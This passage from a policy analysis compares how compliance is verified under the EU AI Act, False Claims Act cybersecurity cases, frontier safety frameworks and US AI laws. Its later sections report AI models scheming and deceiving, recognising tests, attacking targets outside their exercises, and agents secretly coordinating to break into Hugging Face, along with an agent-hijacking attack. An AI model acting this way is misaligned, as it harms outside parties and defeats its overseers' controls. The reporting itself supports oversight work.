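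| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric systems, if it does not | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
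| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Biometric systems include software that identifies people from their faces in a crowd. If police or immigration authorities will use such a system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

For most of the listed uses, the AI Act relies on module A under another name. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will examine its own quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. It may instead decide that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task, though it must document its reasons. That decision could create a scope gap before any assessment begins.

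The act's preamble justifies limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that certifiers' experience is in product safety and AI poses different risks. This reasoning has some merit, since an inexperienced assessor might add cost without finding much. The Commission can later require notified bodies for more of the listed uses.

The rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. An amending law postponed both. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, less than a week before the first deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one aim was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before they had to comply. As of late 2026, no provider has to complete either kind of assessment under the act,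 so nobody can yet measure how accurate the declarations will be.

Missing standards matter more for AI than for a simple product such as a toaster. The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, so without a standard, a provider that assesses itself must also decide what level is appropriate. A provider of biometric systems cannot choose self-assessment until it has standards or EU specifications to apply.

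Checking the declarations afterwards will also be harder. An inspector can buy a toaster anonymously and test it in a laboratory, but to find out whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly, an inspector may need thousands of test applications, the employer's settings and the provider's records. The act lets authorities demand documents and data, and in some cases source code. But they will depend on the provider for much of that evidence, and the provider can update its software after an inspection.

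## What lawsuits over false attestations show about deterrence

Most compliance regimes have few inspectors, so governments would save a lot of money if the threat of a lawsuit could deter false self-attestations without routine checks. The United States has tried this with the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish fraudulent suppliers. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used it against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

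### How the False Claims Act works

A company violates the False Claims Act if it knowingly makes a false claim for government money. A contractor that bills the Navy while hiding that it lacks the security its contract requires can be liable for those bills, even if the goods it delivered were perfect. It must then pay three times what the government lost, plus penalties.

*False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), a review of recent cases by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, as well as lying. So an executive who affirms a security score without asking how staff arrived at it could be liable.

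Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and such suits brought in over $5.3bn of the $6.8bn total. Most of the money came from health care. Nine cybersecurity settlements brought in about $52m, according to Mayer Brown.

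Companies that settle often pay less than triple damages. Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay about $2.04m over security failings on one of its networks. The *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists $972,628 of this as restitution, so the payment is about 2.1 times the government's loss. If a company gains as much as the government loses, a payment of that size deters lying only when the chance of exposure is above 48%. Legal fees and lost contracts lower that threshold, but probably not to a few per cent.

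### Six cases

The table compares six settlements. The times run from the whistleblower's suit, or the government's assessment, to the settlement.

| Contractor | What it stated | What was allegedly true | How it came to light | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | Hackers had tried to break in | The targeted systems also fell short of minimum security requirements | Former senior director of cybersecurity sued | About 7 years | $9m |
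| Raytheon | It would meet the security terms of 29 contracts and subcontracts | It had no security plan for a system it used for them | Former director of engineering sued | Nearly 4 years | $8.4m |
| MORSECORP | Score of 104 | Score of −142 | Head of security sued | About 2 years | $4.6m |
| Penn State | It had gaps and would close them by certain dates | The dates were false | Former head of computing at a research laboratory sued | About 2 years | $1.25m |
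| Georgia Tech | Score of 98 for the whole campus | No campus-wide system existed | Two former members of the security team sued | About 3 years | $875,000 |
| LOGZONE | Score of 110 | Score of −170 | Government assessment | About 2 years | $507,144 |

Only MORSECORP admitted the facts. The other five settled without any court deciding whether the allegations were true.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, submitted a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that the real score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. JD Supra's *Cybersecurity Enforcement* reports that the corrected score was 57 and that nothing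 indicated a leak of protected information.

MORSECORP's original score may have been an honest error, but the company could no longer believe it after July 2022, when an outside expert found the problem and reported it to the company. MORSECORP then did not disclose the problem for 11 months.

LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the Navy, had given itself a perfect score, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* credits government assessors who visited in 2024 with finding the failings, and mentions no whistleblower. Their score was 280 points lower than LOGZONE's, out of a possible difference of 313, which is too large a gap to be explained by competent assessors disagreeing about a few requirements.

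Other false statements are harder to spot by rescoring the same system. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had based its score of 98 on a "fictitious" environment that held none of the Pentagon's data. One of its laboratories, which did sensitive research on cyber-defence, ran no anti-virus software until December 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. Penn State had admitted that it was missing some protections. The Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M* says the university misrepresented when it would add them and did not carry out its plans. An assessor who checked only the current state of Penn State's computers might have confirmed its score.

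The two oldest cases involve alleged omissions by contractors. FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022) reports that Aerojet, which makes rocket engines, had disclosed attempts by state-sponsored hackers, but the whistleblower alleged that it hid how poorly it had protected the systems they attacked. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* describes a Raytheon development system that allegedly lacked a security plan and other required protections between 2015 and 2021.

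### Insiders as inspectors

Whistleblowers started five of these six cases. They also started the cases behind four of six other settlements from 2025 and 2026, including Honeywell's. The government started one of the remaining two, against a company that managed military health benefits. The other began with a confession by Aero Turbine, a California contractor that had shared sensitive Air Force files with a software company in Egypt. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner paid $1.75m and received credit for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

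The case for relying on lawsuits is that insiders do part of an inspector's job. They are there every day, they see systems that the company keeps out of an assessment, and they may know how managers responded to news of a problem. The largest reward in the six cases went to Brian Markus, who received $2.61m of Aerojet's $9m after settling on the second day of the trial, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. In November 2026 the aerospace company ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13m. Their former director of cybersecurity will get $2.35m, according to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026).

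A manager who submits a false score could be exposed by anyone who knows the real one. Suppose each of these people has a 5% chance of going to the government, independently of the others. With one such person, the chance of exposure is 5%. With five it is 23%, and with 20 it is 64%. Large companies with proper security departments should therefore face a much higher risk of exposure than a machine shop with one part-time technician. The technician's reward for reporting would also be smaller. An 18% share of a payment like LOGZONE's would be about $91,000, and the technician might never work in the industry again.

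Some small companies do get caught. Swiss Automation, an Illinois parts maker, paid $421,234 in December 2025 after its former quality control manager sued. But LOGZONE's score of 110 stood for years until government assessors tested it.

### How often false attestations come to light

Mayer Brown counted 15 cybersecurity settlements between October 2021 and March 2026. The LOGZONE, Honeywell and ILC settlements bring the total to at least 18. About 100,000 companies would have needed an outside assessment under the Pentagon's suspended plan, a rough proxy for the number that attest to the 110 requirements. On that estimate, there was roughly one settlement for every 5,600 companies over five years.

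The chance of exposure for a company that lies is higher, because most companies may be telling the truth. How much higher depends on the number of liars:

| Share of 100,000 contractors that knowingly attested falsely | Number | 18 settlements as a share of that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.18% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.036% |

None of these is a reliable detection rate, because nobody knows which row is right. The 18 settlements include universities, a medical device maker and other organisations that may not be among the 100,000. Some cases are missing because courts keep whistleblower suits secret while the government investigates, often for years. In Penn State's case, the parties asked for a long pause so that the Justice Department could finish its investigation, according to *DOJ Continues Crackdown on Cybersecurity Compliance with $1.25M FCA Settlement*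 (2024). Settlement counts also miss successful deterrence, as when a company quietly corrects its score after an employee complains.

The count is more useful for estimating how few contractors could have lied if lawsuits were an adequate deterrent. In the earlier worked example, lying stopped being profitable once the chance of exposure passed 22%. For 18 settlements to represent 22% of the liars, only about 80 of 100,000 contractors could have lied. If another 180 cases were still secret or had ended quietly, the limit would be around 900, or less than 1% of contractors. Lying could be that rare if nearly all contractors are honest, but then their attestations are reliable mostly because of that honesty rather than the lawsuits.

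The penalties also come late. Raytheon settled ten years after the alleged failings began, and by then its parent company had sold the business involved. ILC's alleged violations lasted from 2018 to 2024. Its new owner, Ingersoll Rand, told Starks that it learned of the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and had the company in compliance by October. A buyer can inherit the liability, so it has a good reason to check for violations. But if someone had copied ILC's designs in the previous six years, the repairs and the $13m would not have undone the loss.

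Random re-inspection could help show how well the lawsuits deter false attestations. If government assessors found very few badly overstated scores, the small number of settlements would suggest that most companies report honestly, whereas finding many companies like LOGZONE would mean that insiders mostly stay silent. Until then, lawsuits look like a useful addition to inspection, especially against large companies, but a poor replacement for it.

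### Honest error and uncertain damages

Even a perfect system of whistleblowers would not correct honest errors, because an employee who shares the contractor's misunderstanding has nothing to report. A contractor that takes reasonable care but misreads a requirement doesn't know its statement is false, so it owes nothing under the act. That exemption is fair, and punishing such mistakes would scare careful companies away from government work. But the missing protection leaves the drawings just as exposed as if the contractor had lied.

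The government can also struggle to show what a false statement cost it. Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, has said that these cases are "not about data breaches" but about misrepresentation. But damages depend on the government's loss, which is hard to calculate when the risk may never have led to a theft. Crowell's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin’* (2024) notes that the Penn State settlement, unlike most of the others, gives no figure for restitution, and suggests that the absence of a breach may have made damages harder to prove. The Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) called Georgia Tech's payment surprisingly small.

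### Criminal penalties for executives

Companies pay most of these settlements, so the executive who signed may lose little. Under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false financial reports, but convictions have been rare.

The best-known test of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's criminal penalty for false certification was the trial of Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had overstated its earnings by about $2.7bn. Several former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud. His lawyers blamed those subordinates, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him of every charge. Four years later, in a civil suit by shareholders, an Alabama judge held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9bn.

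The two results are compatible, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and a civil judgment usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A chief executive who relies on reports from others has a plausible defence unless documents or credible witnesses contradict it. Prosecutors who have that evidence can usually charge the executive with fraud anyway, so they have little need for the certification clause. The clause may still make executives more careful, which a count of convictions would not measure.

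### SolarWinds and vague promises

SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers used to break into federal agencies in 2020, had described its security practices in a statement on its website. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they knew of security weaknesses and misled investors about them.

A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The judge held that press releases, blog posts and podcasts praising SolarWinds' commitment to security were too general for investors to rely on. But the fraud claim over the website statement survived, because the statement described specific measures, such as password rules and access limits, that the SEC said the company did not follow.

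The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle. That November they instead asked the court to end the case for good, without explaining what had changed, as McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the commission acted "in the exercise of its discretion". No court decided whether the security statement was false.

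The case worried security managers because the SEC had used the company's internal messages and presentations as evidence. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that this would discourage them from writing down the weaknesses they found. Similarly, the Coors brewery investigated its own emissions and then faced fines based on what it disclosed.

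The July 2024 ruling also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Saying that it takes security seriously commits a company to almost nothing, while a contractor's reported score of 104 can be disproved requirement by requirement. If companies may choose their own wording, a greater risk of lawsuits could make their statements less informative without making their systems safer. The Pentagon avoids much of this problem by prescribing both the requirements and the scoring.

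## What frontier AI developers must state and what others must check

Frontier AI developers attest mainly to requirements they wrote themselves, in a frontier safety framework, whereas defence contractors attest to 110 requirements that the government wrote. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, and New York will do the same from January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on this kind of rule in several other states.

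### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023 and describes it as voluntary. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The company had revised the policy four times since the start of April.

The policy relies on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One concerns models that could automate AI research, and another concerns models that could help someone develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic tests its models against the thresholds and explains in a regular Risk Report why it considers the remaining danger acceptable. It changed the definitions of these two thresholds between its previous report and the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August 2026.

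The first section of the August report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment it has not noticed is "very unlikely" to affect a model's behaviour everywhere. It supports the second of these with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

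Some of these arguments are weaker than the conclusion. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training produced such misalignment. Several moderately strong arguments can add up to a very strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did in the laboratory, could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

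The safeguards include software that monitors how staff use the models, isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and protection against model theft. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the risk assessment. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is still a first-party assessment because Claude is the company's own product, though it may well have found mistakes.

Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the risks are acceptable. When the company introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, it promised external reviewers a text with few or no redactions, but it required a review only in certain circumstances. Since April 2026, it has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic still makes the initial choice of reviewer, but the need for the Trust's approval makes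 it harder to pick a lenient one.

The February rewrite also changed which commitments Anthropic could be caught breaking. Earlier versions had led many readers to believe that the company would stop developing a model if it couldn't make it safe, whatever its competitors did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression and defends the change. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. A flexible policy may suit a technology that changes every few months, but it is harder to audit. An auditor can easily tell whether a company stopped training a model, but can only give an opinion on whether it weighed the risks sensibly.

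### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks differ

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and advises management, which decides. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

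The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". One covers models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, a risk that OpenAI's framework does not track. Both companies largely decide for themselves when to bring in outside testers. Anthropic goes further on paper, with written rules for choosing reviewers and giving them access.

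These differences make the companies hard to compare. Defence contractors with scores of 90 and 60 have at least answered the same questions, but two AI developers can both truthfully report that their models are below every threshold, even if one model is below only because its developer set the thresholds higher.

### What an outsider can confirm

Outsiders can easily confirm that a developer published its framework and see how the wording changed. Anthropic, for example, posts old versions of its policy with the changes marked. Claims about safety are much harder to confirm from public material, as the table shows for Anthropic.

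| Anthropic's statement | Can an outsider confirm it? | What a fuller check would need |
|---|---|---|
| It revised its framework in July 2026 | Yes | Nothing more |
| Its public models refuse to help make weapons | Partly, by asking them | Versions without safeguards, and experts who know which answers are dangerous |
| Its automated system finds at least as many ways around its safeguards as outside hackers do | No | Both lists of findings |
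| It monitors how staff use its models | No | Activity logs, or planted incidents |
| Severe misalignment that it has not noticed is very unlikely | No | Access to the models and their training, and a good deal of judgement |

The claim about the automated system is an example of self-assessment. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many jailbreaks as all those outsiders combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it ran between April and September.

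That may be a real achievement. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and each outside hacker knows only their own findings. An independent checker with both lists could probably settle the matter in a few days.

Anthropic's employees are better placed than outsiders to notice if the public list of its safety goals is misleading. Anthropic removes some details from that list but gives the full version to all full-time staff, its board and the Trust. It also has a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of the framework. This policy matters because insiders started most of the lawsuits over contractors' cybersecurity.

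### The law, duty by duty

Three sets of rules turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties. California's *SB 53*, passed in 2025, was the first in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows it closely. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply with them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
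|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What developers must publish | Framework; a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
| Incidents they must report to government | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
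| What must be true | Statements about catastrophic risk and about following the framework | Much the same | Information given to the Commission |
| Who checks | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | The Commission's AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used them | Much the same | Required by the code, with exceptions |
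| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500m. The number of operations is a rough guide to danger. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with fewer operations, that model can fall outside the law without being any safer.

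Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the published version if it keeps the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare what the company told the public with what it knew. A false statement breaks the law only if the company lacked good faith or a reasonable basis for it, so most honest errors go unpunished, as they do under the False Claims Act.

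An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the bill was already a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The EU goes further on outside evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but not to hire outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice adds that duty for companies that sign it, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for evaluators and can't find any. They must also give some independent researchers free access to their models after release. Companies that don't sign, such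 as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the act.

The exception for a shortage of evaluators is practical, because passing a law doesn't immediately produce people with the necessary expertise. But it also reduces demand for evaluators, which gives people less reason to become one. The Pentagon had a similar problem when it suspended outside assessments partly because it had too few assessors.

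The EU is also the only one of the three whose officials have clear powers to test a model themselves. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and fine a company for giving it misleading information. Under the code, it receives fuller versions of the documents than the public does.

The penalties differ even more than the checks. California's maximum fine of $1m per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20bn a year. If a false safety statement earned that developer $50m by speeding up a release, California would have to prove 50 separate violations to cancel the gain, even if it were certain to catch the company. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600m, enough to deter the lie if the chance of exposure were above about 8%. Lawsuits and lost customers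 would add to either penalty, and may worry a large developer more than California's fine does.

### The first year of SB 53

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing the earlier bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counters in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify anything. The group expects the attorney general to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and suspicion.

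Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a study published that November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argue that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because companies have most of the expertise, but gives government bodies the power to verify the results. They think the law's main value is in producing evidence on which lawmakers can base later rules.

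They also find that much of the law's effect depends on decisions California still has to make. Officials must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort the incident reports they receive. The state also needs more people who can evaluate AI systems, and it must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Finally, it has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster than any reporting schedule allows for.

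Some of the study's contributors have ties to organisations the law affects. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They did the work before moving, and few people know the subject as well as they do. But the study is more optimistic about government verification than the law's text supports. California can act on evidence of a false statement, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to look for that evidence.

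In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that exposed a gap in the reporting rules. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report of this or any other incident in the past year. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute how these conditions apply to an attack that began in a test and hurt nobody.

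Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026 to close such gaps. The bill would require developers to report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100m a year on frontier AI research, and its emergency services office could issue emergency orders.

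State assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, as random assignment did for polluting plants in Gujarat. Evaluators who work inside a company would see more than occasional visitors do, but they might grow close to the people they watch. The bill is still at an early stage in the legislature.

### Three states prepare for auditors

In October 2026, Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credited California, Illinois and Virginia with laying the groundwork for auditing frontier AI. Each has passed a different part of what a working audit system would need.

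| State | What its 2026 law does | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires an independent audit every year and sets rules for access to, retention of and publication of the results | Yes, large frontier developers |
| California | Sets criteria for audit organisations and creates a register of auditors | No |
| Virginia | Tells a legislative commission to study and recommend a licensing system for auditors | No |

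Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also requires developers to publish a framework, update it each year and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The act goes beyond SB 53 by requiring an auditor to check even if nobody suspects a violation. But the developer still writes the framework, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company followed one that prevents very little.

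Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September. SB 813 sets out how the state will designate independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess whether AI systems and their developers comply with state law. A state agency will bring together working groups to develop the standards and procedures. AB 1405 creates the register, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

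The laws therefore restrict who may sell these audits but do not require anyone to buy one. As de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, they do not by themselves lead to any model being audited.

Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because California would be creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. Auditors could then have to meet several sets of requirements. But requiring audits before setting standards for auditors also has drawbacks. Illinois requires audits although no state has finished deciding what makes an auditor competent, and under the European medical device rules, it took a long time to approve enough assessors after the duty to use them began.

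### Voluntary promises

Developers have also agreed to outside checks without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised internal safety controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

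In early December the companies each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards it is supposed to check. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company also hires its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did.

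### Who would do the checking under federal law

Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe how they differ:

| Bill | Who would do the checking | What the check would decide |
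|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether the government approves a model for release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Whether a model meets government standards before the company uses or releases it |

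The SAFE AI Act would change the most. Developers would no longer choose their own checkers, and the government would write the standard, which would address the two largest weaknesses of the present system. Checks would also start before a company uses a model internally, because a dangerous model could do harm even at that stage. But most of the Act's measures would not begin for 18 months, and the government would have to compete for evaluators with AI companies that can pay far more.

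Under the MONITOR Act, private assessors would have unusual power because their work would help determine whether a company may sell its main product. If developers can choose their assessors, the assessors could face more pressure to be lenient than company auditors do, because an audit rarely puts all of a client's sales at risk.

OpenAI supports compulsory audits. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in the original FRONTIER Act, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company supported only parts of the bill. A few days earlier, it had backed both of California's audit laws.

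Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Even bills with support in both parties have moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

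## What outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers has found

Outsiders were checking frontier AI developers for several years before any law required it. Some can only read what a developer publishes, while others test its models or examine its internal records after something has gone wrong. Those with more access have generally found more that the developer had missed.

### Scores based on public documents

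In 2023, leading AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

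A zero means that the researchers found nothing public to give the company credit for. The company may still have excellent security for its weights and prefer not to describe it. A company could also raise its score by publishing more, without changing anything else.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They rate the content of the frameworks, not how well companies follow them.

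In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore violated SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" risk for hacking, which the group said required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

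OpenAI wrote the disputed passage and was the first to interpret it. Even if everyone accepted its interpretation, an outsider would still need to know how well the model could work by itself, and would have to rely largely on OpenAI's own tests to find out.

### Tests with access to a model

An outsider with access to a model may find problems that its developer missed. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business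 day.

A developer can fix a security flaw with little trouble, but a finding about a model's general behaviour can threaten a release. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model. It then released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's finding applied to the early version, so the public depended on Anthropic for assurance about the released version.

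The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for several developers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on its tests of an OpenAI model before release. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people install. During simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model tries to do, not what a customer could get it to do. AISI can publish such a finding but has no legal power to delay a release.

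These tests all depended on the developer's cooperation, and each covered only certain behaviour. AISI also tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.7 for willingness to sabotage safety research. Anthropic later found in its own records that Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company during a hacking exercise, a different problem that AISI's sabotage tests would not have revealed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

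The most detailed outside investigation so far followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by running programs themselves) could exploit software flaws.

OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

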